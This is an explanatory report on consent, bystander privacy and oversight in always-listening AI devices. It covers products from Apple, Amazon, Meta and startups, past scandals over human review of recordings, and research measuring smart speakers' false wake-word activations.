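# Consent and Oversight in Always-Listening AI Devices

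## What always-listening devices are and whom they affect

An always-listening device has a microphone, and sometimes a camera, that processes its surroundings continuously, even when its owner hasn't started it. It may be a watch, a pair of glasses, a pendant or a home speaker. Many listen for a command. Some turn the conversation around them into notes, and a few also draft emails or suggest purchases that nobody requested.

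Suppose a woman orders coffee while her Apple Watch is running Siri Recap, a note-taking feature that Apple was testing in late 2026. The barista mentions that his sister is ill and that he may leave his job to look after her. That evening, the Siri app on the woman's phone shows a title and some key points from the conversation. The woman is the *wearer*, the person who owns and uses the device (the term also covers the owner of a home speaker). The barista is a *bystander*, anyone other than the wearer whose speech or image the device may capture, whether or not they are talking to the wearer. The man behind her in the queue is also a bystander. The third party is Apple, whose servers wrote the summary from a condensed text that her phone sent them.

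Apple built several protections for bystanders into Siri Recap. It does not label who said what, and it favours conversations that the wearer takes part in, so it should mostly leave out the man in the queue. But if someone says a name aloud, the name can end up in the summary. Apple also designed the summaries to omit some sensitive material, such as financial data, government-assigned identifiers and authentication data. These examples do not include a sister's illness. MacRumors' *Three All-New 'Audio Intelligence' Features Arrive With Apple Watch Series 12* (2026) also mentions more serious intended settings than a café, including team meetings and parent-teacher conferences.

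### Waiting, capturing and acting

People use "always listening" for three functions that ask very different things of a bystander.

The most familiar always-listening devices wait for a wake word, a spoken phrase that signals a request. Amazon's Echo speakers, for example, listen for "Alexa". The microphone stays on, but the device is not supposed to keep anything said before the wake word. When Amazon (2026) announced a new Echo Dot on 28 October, it said that hundreds of millions of customers were using the new version of Alexa.

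Ambient capture means continuously converting surrounding speech or images into text, summaries or memories, without a wake word. Siri Recap does this. The wearer can switch it on by hand or set a schedule, such as "only at work" or "never at night", and can therefore capture months of conversations with colleagues after changing a setting once.

A proactive assistant offers information or acts without a request from its wearer. A model or a rule decides when it should speak or act. The nearest example on the market is the "Actions" feature of Bee, Amazon's wearable recorder of daily life. Amazon explains that when a wearer mentions needing to send an email or schedule a meeting, Actions can draft the email, create the invite "and handle it for you". The wearer may have been talking to a friend at the time. Amazon's wording doesn't make clear whether Bee only drafts the email or also sends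 it, which matters because the wearer can't take back a sent email. In its October 2026 launch announcement for newer Bee models, Amazon (2026) mentioned only drafting follow-up emails and creating calendar invites.

A product can have any of these functions without the others. A phone can alert its owner that it is time to leave for the airport without being asked and without listening to anything. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype, built on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, that streams sound and about one video frame per second to Google's Gemini model. Through a software agent, it can fill a shopping cart, write emails and control lights. It captures constantly and can act, but it is not proactive, because it does these things when the wearer asks. Four of the researchers wore it in daily life, and they started all 555 logged interactions by speaking.

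Apple's Live Rewind is harder to classify. Double-pressing the watch's crown shows the last 15 seconds of conversation as text. The wearer has to request the text, as with a wake word, but it shows what people said before she requested it.

### Devices on sale or announced by December 2026

Apple put the Watch Series 12 on sale on 18 September, starting at $399 (Apple, 2026). Siri Recap and Live Rewind, which run only on that watch and the Ultra 4, arrived in a test version for developers on 3 November, according to *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (Snell, 2026). Both work only in English for now. Apple has delayed them in the EU and does not offer them in China or to anyone under 18. Apple says the watch and phone delete the sound after processing it. Both features produce text that the wearer can save, export or delete, and neither acts on what it captures.

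Amazon's Bee goes further. Amazon bought the startup behind it in 2025 and announced two new models on 15 October 2026. Bee Frontier is worn on the wrist or clipped to clothing and runs for up to seven days on a charge, while Bee Eclipse attaches magnetically to the back of a phone and lasts more than 21 days. Both can therefore listen with few breaks for charging, unlike a watch that has to come off the wrist every day. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon launches two new portable AI listening devices* (2026), a Reuters story, describes them as recording people's information throughout the day, whereas Amazon stresses that Bee never stores audio. Both descriptions are accurate, because Bee keeps transcripts instead of audio. Siri Recap does not keep transcripts. Amazon says that only the customer can open Bee's transcripts unless the customer shares them.

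Some home speakers now have cameras. Amazon's Echo Studio with Home Camera went on sale on 28 October at $249.99. Its owner can reorder cereal by holding up the box, or view the room from a phone while away, so the device also affects bystanders such as guests, cleaners and babysitters. Alexa has also started to provide information before the customer asks for it, a feature of the current version, Alexa+, that Amazon (2026) promoted at a trade show in January.

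Meta's Ray-Ban glasses carry microphones and a camera at eye level. The wearer normally says "Hey Meta" to call the assistant, which can then answer questions about the view, take a picture or send a message. The glasses matter partly because devices like them are spreading quickly. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research in which worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays, the type that established Meta in this market, rose 210% from 2023 to 2024. In each half of 2025, shipments were more than double those of a year earlier.

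Pendants and clips are at the cheap end of the market, and startups make most of them. Plaud sells small recorders that transcribe and summarise meetings, and The Star's *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026) names it as a competitor to Bee. Friend's pendant, which began shipping in 2025, listens through the day and sends the wearer chatty text messages, some of them unprompted. It is therefore proactive, but it cannot book or buy anything. Several earlier gadgets of this kind failed.

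OpenAI's device is so far known only from press reports. In February, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the company was working with Apple's former design chief on a speaker that would use a camera to learn about its users and their surroundings, along with a smart lamp and possibly glasses. In July, Bloomberg's sources said the speaker would run on a battery so that people could carry it from room to room, have parts that move by themselves to make it seem alive, and draw on personal information such as emails to build a picture of its owner, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. It would also respond to messages and control appliances, but the reports do not establish how much it would do unasked. Bloomberg later put the price at more than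 $300, according to Mendes (2026), in *Report shares new pricing and design details about OpenAI’s first device*. As of July, OpenAI planned to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027, according to Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*.

### Why companies want continuous context, and what wearers get

Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and iPhone and later founded the home-device company Nest, gave Edwards (2026) this explanation for OpenAI's interest in hardware in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*. An AI model gives better, faster answers when it has more context about where the user is, what is going on around them and who is speaking. The iPhone has the sensors to supply that context, but Apple withholds it for privacy reasons. So OpenAI must put microphones, cameras and location sensors in its own product, which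 Fadell calls "basically a stripped-out smartphone without a screen on it".

Fadell does not work for OpenAI and was guessing at its plans. He also somewhat overstates the obstacle. An iPhone app can use the microphone, camera and location once the owner permits it, but Apple makes it hard to run all of them in the background all day or to read what other apps hold. Still, the core of his argument is plausible. It implies that the restrictions protecting the phone's owner also give a rival a reason to put a second microphone in the same room, where other people have no say over either one.

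Context also has a more direct commercial use. A customer who connects Bee to Amazon.com can mention running out of something in conversation and then find product recommendations for it on the Amazon homepage. Amazon presents this as a way to remember items such as dish soap, but it also lets the company learn what people want before they search for it.

Wearers also benefit from these devices. Apple's Sound Recognition on the watch alerts deaf and hard-of-hearing people to sirens, alarms, doorbells or a crying baby, even when their phone is elsewhere. This is probably the least controversial form of continuous listening, because the watch listens for a short list of sounds and doesn't transcribe conversations. For the same reason, it is a poor argument for Siri Recap. Live Rewind is a closer comparison, because it lets someone with poor hearing read a sentence they missed, but to do so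 it must briefly transcribe the person who said it.

The conflict with bystanders is harder to avoid for people with memory loss, since they mostly need to recall time spent with others. Berry, Kapur and colleagues (2007), in *The use of a wearable camera, SenseCam, as a pictorial diary*, studied a woman with severe memory damage from brain inflammation. She wore a camera that took several hundred pictures a day. After reviewing the pictures, she could recall about 80% of recent events, compared with roughly 49% when she used a written diary. The study involved only one patient, and the camera recorded no speech. AI summaries might help such a person more, or they might do harm. Apple warns that its summaries may omit or misunderstand important details and advises checking them with the people involved, but someone with amnesia would have difficulty noticing that a check is needed.

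For everyone else, the gain is mainly convenience. Liu and colleagues found that 12 participants in a laboratory test finished tasks 13–37% faster with VisionClaw than with either an agent that could not see or glasses that could not act.

### The butler and the vanishing computer

Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, described the idea behind these products in a 1991 essay for *Scientific American*, *The Computer for the 21st Century*. He expected every room to have hundreds of small networked computers that fit so well into ordinary life that people would stop noticing them, and he named this "ubiquitous computing". He also warned that computers that could sense everyone near them might make past totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy".

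Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of the MIT Media Lab, instead wanted an interface that behaved like a well-trained English butler. In *Being Digital* (1995), he imagined software that answers the phone, recognises the caller, decides whether to disturb its user and occasionally tells a white lie on the user's behalf. Such an agent is useful because it has intimate knowledge of its user.

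Weiser thought this was a mistake. In a 1992 talk at the Media Lab, he said that ubiquitous computing did not need agents of this kind. One of his examples was an aircraft cockpit. A designer could install an artificial copilot that shouts at the pilot to turn right and descend, which demands the pilot's attention and takes over the judgement. Or the designer could improve the pilot's own judgement by making the positions of nearby aircraft so apparent that the pilot would no more fly into one than walk into a wall.

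Amazon's marketing now borrows from both men. The company says its products "disappear into the background", as Weiser wanted, and anticipate what customers will need, as a butler would. The combination is less comfortable than either idea alone. A butler has to overhear the household to serve it well, but guests can see him, while they may not notice a device designed to disappear.

### Consent, context and oversight

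Valid consent has four parts. In the café, the barista's consent is *informed* if he knows that the watch is capturing, what it keeps and where the text goes. It is *specific* if he agrees to this capture for this purpose, so agreeing to meeting notes does not cover shopping recommendations. It is *freely given* if he can refuse without being penalised, which is doubtful when he cannot leave the counter. It is *revocable* if he can withdraw it later with some effect, such as a change to the summary on a customer's phone.

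The scene may be wrong in ways that consent does not capture. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared that information. Her theory describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes. A patient's diagnosis, for example, may properly go to a specialist but not to an employer. Glenn Fleishman gives a more everyday example in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026). His gym has signs that forbid live streaming and ask members who film their own workouts to keep others out of the shot. The members share an understanding of what the room is for, even though none of them has a secret to protect.

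Under the theory, encryption solves only part of the barista's problem. If Apple's protections work as it describes, only the customer he chose to tell learns about his sister. But the terms have changed, because he offered a remark that she would half remember, and she now has a note that she can save indefinitely and export to another app. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* quotes Tom Mainelli, an analyst at the research firm IDC, who sees Apple balancing always-listening AI against respect for the privacy of the user, who in this case is the customer and not the barista.

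Oversight is a person's ability to know what the assistant is doing, understand it, stop it in time and reverse it. Siri Recap gives the wearer a fair amount of oversight: the watch notifies her when a scheduled session starts or stops, she can turn it off from Control Center, and she can delete a summary from all her devices. Oversight is harder when an assistant emails someone because of a remark it overheard, since she may not know there is anything to stop, and deleting her copy of the email does not delete the recipient's. Only the wearer has these controls. For the barista's sake, Apple just advises the wearer to "consider those around you where conversations might be private or sensitive".

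## What went wrong with earlier devices

Apple's advice that wearers consider the people around them has a precedent. In February 2014, Google published a list of dos and don'ts for people testing Google Glass, a $1,500 headset shaped like spectacles, with a camera and a small screen above one eye. Google told them to ask permission before filming others and not to be "creepy or rude". In January 2015, it stopped selling Glass to consumers.

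Privacy concerns explain less of the failure of Glass, and of the pins and pendants that came after it, than people often claim. Several of these products sold poorly because they did very few things well. Meanwhile, the companies behind the most serious privacy failures, in which strangers listened to or watched people at home, went on selling millions of devices.

### Google Glass

Google promised that its Glass headset would provide photos, directions and messages without a phone in the hand. The first testers, called Explorers, received it in April 2013, and Google opened sales to the US public a year later. The wearer woke the headset with a tap or a tilt of the head, then said "OK, Glass" and a command. So Glass did not listen all day, and its battery was far too small to film all day. But people nearby couldn't easily tell whether it was filming, and they reacted to what it might be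 doing.

Some people objected to Google Glass before they had ever met a wearer. The 5 Point Cafe, a Seattle bar, announced a ban in March 2013, partly as a joke and partly for publicity. The hostility became more serious in February 2014, when a woman showing off her Glass in a San Francisco bar said that other customers had abused and attacked her. Witnesses suggested that the customers were upset that they might be on camera.

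Other bans had little to do with bystanders. Las Vegas casinos barred Glass because Nevada restricts recording devices near gambling. In October 2014, two film industry groups declared a "zero-tolerance policy" toward recording devices during films, which *Movie theaters* (Mangalindan, 2014) describes as an update to their anti-piracy rules. Cinema operators were free to ignore the guidelines, according to *US theaters advised to ban 'smart' watches and glasses* (2014), so the common claim that American cinemas banned Glass is overstated. The industry wanted to protect its films and would have objected to recording even with no bystanders present.

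Google ended consumer sales of Glass on 19 January 2015, saying it was ready to "put on our big kid shoes", as DW's *Google to stop consumer sales of Glass* (2015) reported. Two months later, Astro Teller, who ran the Google laboratory that created Glass, said Google had let the test programme draw "too much attention" before the product was ready, according to Geier's *This is where Google says Glass went all wrong* (2015). That explanation is convenient for an executive because it blames the publicity rather than the idea. But CIO's *GoogleX exec* reports that Teller also accepted that Google had to fix the battery and privacy problems, and adds that Glass was never close to ready for an official launch. A post-mortem in The Conversation listed cost, battery life and appearance as well as privacy.

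Google went on selling versions of Glass to businesses until 2023, and companies such as Boeing tested it in factories. A screen above the eye is useful to a factory worker whose hands are full, and the people nearby are colleagues who know what the headset is for. Glass's survival there therefore fits both explanations for its failure with consumers, that it lacked a purpose and that it was worn in the wrong places. Privacy concerns probably did real damage to a product that was already weak, mainly by making Glass embarrassing to wear, as the nickname "Glasshole" for its wearers suggests.

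### The people who checked the recordings

The home speakers and phone assistants of the late 2010s found buyers easily, but three news reports in 2019 revealed problems with the devices' data handling.

All three concerned the same practice, in which a company gives human reviewers a sample of recordings to improve speech recognition. A reviewer listens to a clip, types out what people said, compares this with the software's version and notes whether the assistant responded properly. Reviewers are particularly useful for studying false activations, in which a device behaves as if it had heard its wake word when nobody said it, because the software cannot reliably find its own mistakes of this kind. But people are also least likely to have agreed to these recordings.

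Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that Amazon used thousands of workers around the world to review Alexa recordings, with some reviewing as many as 1,000 clips in a shift. Two workers in Romania heard what they believed was a sexual assault. They said that when they asked for guidance, Amazon told them it was not the company's job to interfere. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant clips from a contractor. It found that 153 were recorded without anyone saying the wake phrase, and its reporters identified some of the speakers from details such as addresses. Because a contractor chose to leak these clips, they can't be used to estimate how often Google's devices recorded people by mistake.

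Later that month, a contractor told The Guardian that people reviewing Siri clips regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. The contractor said accidental recordings came most often from the Apple Watch and the HomePod speaker. The watch could record up to 30 seconds, according to the contractor, which is twice what Live Rewind now shows on purpose.

The companies answered that reviewers heard only a tiny share of recordings. Google put it at about 0.2% and Apple at less than 1% of daily Siri activations. But hundreds of millions of devices handle so many requests that even a small share is a great many recordings. The companies had not made it clear to customers that people might be listening. Apple apologised and suspended the programme, then later resumed it with only its own employees and only recordings from customers who had opted in. Google also began asking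 customers first, while Amazon let them opt out of review. None of the three asked the other people in the room for consent, and it is hard to see how they could have.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded people by accident, about nine hours of its profit at the time. The settlement became public in January 2025, and Apple did not admit wrongdoing. Owners of Siri devices could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. A guest whom a HomePod had accidentally recorded, but who owned no Apple device, could claim nothing. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about its assistant and also denied wrongdoing.

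In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion. Even when parents did ask, the agencies said, Amazon failed to delete the written transcripts from all its databases. According to the FTC, Amazon had a motive to keep the recordings because children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings valuable for training Alexa. Amazon disputed the claims but agreed to pay $25 million and to delete inactive child accounts.

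Although the technology in this case is older, the transcripts make it relevant to current devices such as Bee and Siri Recap, which also keep text rather than audio. Discarding the audio prevents a contractor in another country from hearing someone's voice, but it does little for a person who is worried about what they said, because the transcript still records it.

People kept buying the devices after the revelations. Amazon said in January 2019, three months before Bloomberg's report, that more than 100 million devices with Alexa had been sold. By May 2023, the month of the FTC case, the figure was over half a billion.

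### Humane and Rabbit

Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, wanted its AI Pin to take over much of what a phone does. The pin attached magnetically to clothing, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699, plus $24 a month. Humane also considered bystanders. The pin had no wake word, so the wearer had to touch it before speaking, and a light came on when the camera or microphone was in use.

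Humane's AI Pin went on sale in April 2024 to terrible reviews. Marques Brownlee, one of the most popular technology reviewers on YouTube, called it one of the worst products he had ever reviewed. Fortune (2025) reports that he found it slow and unreliable, with a terrible battery, and could name nothing it did better than a smartphone. In June, Humane recalled the charging case because it might catch fire. The Verge obtained sales figures showing that customers returned more pins than they bought between May and August. Humane had aimed to sell 100,000 pins but sold about 10,000, according to PYMNTS's *Humane, Whose AI Pin Flopped, to Sell Assets to HP*.

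In February 2025, the computer maker HP agreed to buy most of what was left of Humane, including its software, technical staff and more than 300 patents and patent applications, for $116 million. Investors had put in $230 million. HP did not want the pins, and Humane announced that they would stop working on 28 February, though they could still report their battery level. Only customers whose $699 pins had shipped on or after 15 November could get a refund, according to TechSpot.

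Rabbit's R1, a small orange box with a screen, was the more interesting failure because the company claimed it could act for its owner. When Rabbit launched the device in January 2024, it said the R1 ran on a "large action model" that had learned to operate apps as a person does. The owner would ask for a taxi or a meal, and the R1 would order it. The device cost $199 with no subscription and attracted about 100,000 orders within months.

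When it shipped that spring, the R1 connected to four services: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Reviewers found even these unreliable. The owner logged in to each service through Rabbit's website, and Rabbit's servers then kept the session open so that its software could use the account. An assistant that can order dinner needs this kind of access, or something close to it, so a security lapse at its maker may expose the owner's accounts with other companies as well as whatever the device has recorded.

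In June 2024, a group of outside developers called Rabbitude said it had found several access keys written directly into Rabbit's code. The group said that anyone with the key to the service that generated the R1's voice could read every reply any R1 had ever given, including replies with personal information, or alter the replies of every R1. Rabbit replaced the keys, blamed an employee for leaking them and said it knew of no theft of customer data. Nobody has shown that the lapse exposed customers' accounts with other services. In July, Rabbit disclosed that the R1 had been storing logs its owner couldn't erase, so someone who stole an R1 or bought one used might have been able to read them.

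Neither product provides much evidence about whether people will tolerate always-on microphones. Owners had to hold down a button to talk to the R1, and its camera faced into the casing when idle. Humane and Rabbit had both adopted the restraint that privacy advocates ask for, but people still complained that their devices were useless. If anything, their experience gives later companies a commercial reason to abandon that restraint, because a device that can use only what its owner has just said to it has trouble competing with a phone.

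### Friend

Friend's $129 pendant listens all day. The company's founder, Avi Schiffmann, sold it as a companion, so critics could not fault it for failing at tasks such as booking a taxi.

In September 2025, Schiffmann spent more than $1 million on New York subway advertisements for Friend. People wrote messages all over them about surveillance and making real friends instead. Schiffmann said he had expected this and had left plenty of white space for it. Wired gave the pendant to two writers that month and published their joint review under the headline "I Hate My Friend". One of them wore it to a gathering of people who worked in AI, who were probably more tolerant of such a device than most, and a guest accused her of wearing a wire. The other found his pendant condescending and argued with it.

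The graffiti is the closest any of these cases comes to a public rejection of continuous listening, but it was at least as much about loneliness and machines as about microphones. Most of the people who wrote it had presumably never encountered one of the pendants. Friend had reportedly sold only about 3,000 by that autumn, so it is hard to tell a dislike of eavesdropping from a lack of interest in a pendant that gave irritable replies.

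### The reviewers in Nairobi

The events of 2019 happened again with Meta's glasses, this time with images and video. In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. The workers labeled images and video from the glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret them, and checked transcripts to see whether the assistant had answered adequately. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said, as quoted in Fortune (2026).

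The workers described footage of people having sex and using the toilet. In one case, the BBC reported in a story MyJoyOnline carried, a man's glasses were still recording in a bedroom when a woman, apparently his wife, came in and undressed. Workers also saw bank details, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Meta's software was supposed to blur faces before review, but the Swedish papers reported that it sometimes failed.

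People who sent such footage to Meta probably often did so by accident. When the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, the glasses take a picture and send it to Meta's servers. Earlier software took one only if the question included particular words such as "look". Meta later relaxed this rule, so that a wearer could ask, "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" UploadVR points out that the change made accidental pictures far more likely, because the glasses can mishear ordinary speech as "Hey Meta" and take a picture in response. Live AI, a mode for continuous conversation with the assistant, can send video in the same way.

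Meta did not deny that contractors saw such material. It said that people sometimes review what wearers share with Meta AI to improve the product, that other companies do the same, and that "we get clear user consent". Accounts differ on how much choice wearers have. According to Fortune, the review follows when wearers opt in to sharing data for training, but the Swedish papers reported that wearers who want to use the assistant cannot turn off the processing of images on Meta's servers. In either case, the "user" in Meta's statement is the man who owned the glasses, not the woman in the bedroom.

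Less than two months after the story appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which made 1,108 workers redundant with six days' notice. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any such failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who had spoken to workers on the project, believes Meta was punishing the workers for talking, and that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Meta has not answered that allegation. Meta also said it paused the work while it looked into the claims, which is consistent with either explanation.

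The workers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check each incident. Still, Meta has confirmed the practice, and the incidents are much like those that reviewers of Alexa and Siri recordings described seven years earlier. Data protection authorities in Britain and Kenya began inquiries. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that a US lawsuit by buyers of the glasses expanded on 31 August to include people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. Meta says it will fight the claims.

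### What happens to the recordings when a company is sold

Startups make many of these devices, and startups tend to close or get bought. A bystander who trusts a friend's pendant is therefore also trusting whoever might own its manufacturer in two years.

Humane's collapse hurt its customers, but it gave some protection to the people they had photographed. Biometric Update's *Humane is bricking AI Pins following $116M HP buyout* reports that the company said it would permanently delete "all customer data, including personal identifiable information" from its servers. That should have included any picture of a dinner guest in a customer's account. But according to Engadget, Humane also encouraged customers to download their data first and gave them ten days to do so, so the guest's picture may still exist on someone's laptop. Nobody had a duty to tell the guest about the deadline, and Humane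 would not have known whom to tell.

Bee, by contrast, kept running after Amazon bought it in July 2025, so wearers did not lose their transcripts. But the people in those transcripts had spoken near a wristband from a small startup with no retail business, and the product now belongs to the largest online retailer in the US and offers optional shopping recommendations. This may be harmless if Amazon keeps the transcripts as private as it promises. Still, nothing prompted a friend who had been comfortable with the wristband in 2024 to reconsider after the sale.

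In December 2025, Meta bought Limitless, which made a $99 pendant that recorded and transcribed conversations. Limitless stopped selling the pendant as soon as it announced the deal. It promised existing customers support until at least December 2026 if they accepted new terms, but in several places, including the EU and Britain, it closed the service and gave customers about two weeks to download their data. The outcome for bystanders the pendant had recorded therefore depended on where its wearer lived and whether the wearer accepted the new terms. An owner who did not like Meta could export everything and leave, but a colleague whose meetings had been recorded could do neither and might not have known the recordings existed.

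Wearers have some protection if a company buys the maker of their device and changes its privacy rules. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC warned both companies that WhatsApp still had to honour its existing privacy promises to users. But that protection depends on a promise, and the makers of these devices make nearly all of their promises to customers, so bystanders who are recorded get little protection from it.

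### Whether privacy sank them

Public objections do not seem to be enough to make a product fail. Meta's glasses have a camera at eye level, like Glass, and come from a company with a poor reputation for privacy. Yet EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* reports that the two companies had sold only 2 million between October 2023 and February 2025.

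The reports from Nairobi did not cause an obvious collapse in sales either. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that Meta shipped 22% more glasses without displays in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Captures 94% of No-Display AI Glasses Shipments in First Half* (2026). That figure counts shipments to shops rather than sales, but shops do not usually order more of a product that customers have stopped buying.

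Privacy problems alone don't explain why earlier devices failed. Humane and Rabbit failed primarily because their devices served customers poorly, and Google Glass had many problems besides its camera. Alexa devices and Meta's glasses worked well enough, cost much less than Glass, and kept selling despite worse scandals than any Glass had caused.

Sales are a bad measure of whether bystanders mind a device, because they count only the choices of people who benefit from it. A bystander's objection can affect sales only indirectly, if she makes the wearer's life unpleasant or persuades a government to step in. Critics of Google Glass managed the first because anyone could recognise a wearer from across a bar. One of the main improvements in Ray-Ban's smart glasses was to make the camera harder to notice. The frames look like ordinary sunglasses, apart from the camera lenses and a small light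 in the corner. This makes them more attractive to buy, and it also removes much of the social pressure that Glass wearers faced.

Governments have started to respond, which may yet affect sales. On 5 October 2026, Norway said it would propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in places such as parks, beaches and schools, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Two weeks later, EssilorLuxottica reported that quarterly revenue from its wearables, which include hearing devices as well as AI glasses, had grown 20% in a year. That is slow for a product whose sales had more than tripled the year before. The company's share price had nearly halved since the previous autumn, and analysts attributed the start of that slump partly to privacy worries, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses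 worries*. They also cited the company's governance and doubts about how many glasses it could sell, and Google was about to launch a competitor. It is too early to say how much of the slowdown, if any, comes from people who dislike being filmed.

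## How a device turns a room's speech into text and memory

Someone who speaks near an always-listening device may leave a recording on a company's server, a few lines of text on a stranger's phone, or nothing. The outcome depends on what happens to the audio between the microphone and storage.

The microphone in an iPhone or Apple Watch measures the sound wave 16,000 times a second, according to Apple. An always-listening device stores such measurements in a rolling buffer, a small, fixed amount of memory in which new sound overwrites the oldest. At Apple's rate, 15 seconds of sound is 240,000 numbers, which is very little for a modern chip to hold.

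A device needs a buffer because software can recognise a phrase only after someone has finished saying it. The buffer also lets the device send slightly more than people expect. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) took control of an Amazon Echo, decrypted its traffic, and found that when it activated, it sent Amazon about half a second of sound from before the wake word. Half a second is only a word or two, but Live Rewind uses the same method with a buffer that holds several sentences.

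Software then picks out the sound worth processing. A small model can detect that someone is speaking without identifying the words, which saves battery power. A home speaker then waits for its wake word and sends the request to a server for transcription. An ambient capture device transcribes whatever speech it detects, and usually summarises the text and stores the result.

### Wake words as a threshold

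Wake word software scores how closely recent sound matches one phrase. In the version that Apple's *Hey Siri* describes, a neural network takes a fifth of a second of sound at a time and estimates how well it fits each part of the phrase. The software adds up these estimates, and the total peaks just after someone finishes saying "Hey Siri". If the total is above a threshold, Siri activates.

No threshold avoids both kinds of error. A high one makes the device miss people who mumble or talk over a running tap, while a low one makes it activate when someone says something similar to the wake word. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined scored sounds from 0 to 1 and normally activated above 0.57. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the device was playing music or in a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out over other sound. So if the phrase "a lesson" scored 0.5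 as a match for "Alexa", the Echo would ignore it in a quiet room but activate while playing a song.

Companies add further checks to catch false activations. The Echo's own detector was under 2 megabytes, so Amazon ran a more powerful one on its servers to confirm each activation. If the servers found no wake word, they signaled the Echo to stop sending audio. This took a second or two, and by then Amazon had received at least that much sound from the room.

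Apple describes a longer chain for Siri. A low-power detector runs all the time, and a "checker" examines any likely match more closely. Speaker verification software checks whether the voice saying the phrase belongs to the enrolled user. A last filter analyses the whole utterance to judge whether the speaker was addressing Siri. Apple's paper *Device-Directed Speech Detection* reports an "equal error rate" of 4% for a filter of this kind. At that setting, the filter lets through 4% of the false activations that reach it and rejects 4% of genuine requests. Engineers can make it stricter, but customers will then have to repeat themselves more often.

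### How often speakers activated by mistake

In 2020, two research teams measured false activations by playing hours of recorded speech to smart speakers and watching for their lights to come on.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues put seven speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, including *The Office* and *Narcos*. They did this twice in the US and twice in Britain. A camera recorded the speakers' lights, and the team used subtitles to exclude cases in which a character had said the wake word.

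Dubois and colleagues report that the worst devices averaged about 0.4 false activations an hour across all the shows. The most quoted figure, 0.95 an hour, comes from one device, a Google Home Mini, during one show, *The West Wing*. Even the 0.4 average is a little high as an hourly rate, because the team counted each passage that activated a speaker in either of two rounds, then divided by the length of one round, and most of these passages did not activate the speaker every time.

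The activations were usually short, but on Apple's HomePod half lasted at least four seconds and a tenth at least ten, which is long enough to catch a sentence or two. The researchers found no evidence that the speakers were constantly recording, but almost every time a speaker's light came on by mistake, it also sent audio to the company.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor taped to each. They played 13 day-long samples of television, news and speech recordings. Microsoft's Cortana produced 197 false activations, "Alexa" 99, Google's speaker 16 and the HomePod 8. Most came from similar-sounding phrases, such as "a city" for "Hey Siri" and "OK, cool" for "OK Google". Six hours of noises without speech or music caused no false activations. The companies' servers also accepted about half of the sounds that had triggered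 the speakers as the wake word, depending on which wake word was used, although Microsoft's servers rejected all but 8 of Cortana's 197.

The HomePod was among the worst speakers in one study and the best in the other, with hourly rates that differ by a factor of about 15. Some of the gap probably comes from how the teams counted. Schönherr's team replayed each suspect passage ten times to confirm it, and the HomePod's errors were harder to reproduce than Amazon's or Google's. Dubois's team included passages that had activated a speaker only once. The shows and software versions also differed. It would therefore be unwise to rank today's speakers from either study or to quote a single rate as normal.

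Both results are also old, and both teams played recordings full of speech instead of observing smart speakers in ordinary homes, which are often quiet. Apple's 4% figure is more recent, but it measures one filter, not how often a speaker activates in a home. Accidental activations still happen, however. Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?* describes one in which the writer was typing alone in a silent house when Siri said it wasn't sure which Bill he meant. He adds that saying "seriously" regularly activates it.

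Even a low rate of false activations produces many recordings when millions of speakers are in use. If a speaker activates falsely 0.1 times an hour, a quarter of the rate for the worst devices in the Dubois study, it does so 1.6 times over a 16-hour day, which a family might barely notice. Across a million speakers, that is 1.6 million false activations a day. If each lasts four seconds, the devices record nearly 1,800 hours of sound a day from people who were not talking to them.

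The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If people talk near the speaker for only four hours a day, it falls to 400,000. If a filter on the device then stops 96% of those before any sound leaves the house, 16,000 remain. But Amazon alone has sold more than half a billion Alexa devices, and for every hundred million in use, the 16,000 becomes 1.6 million again.

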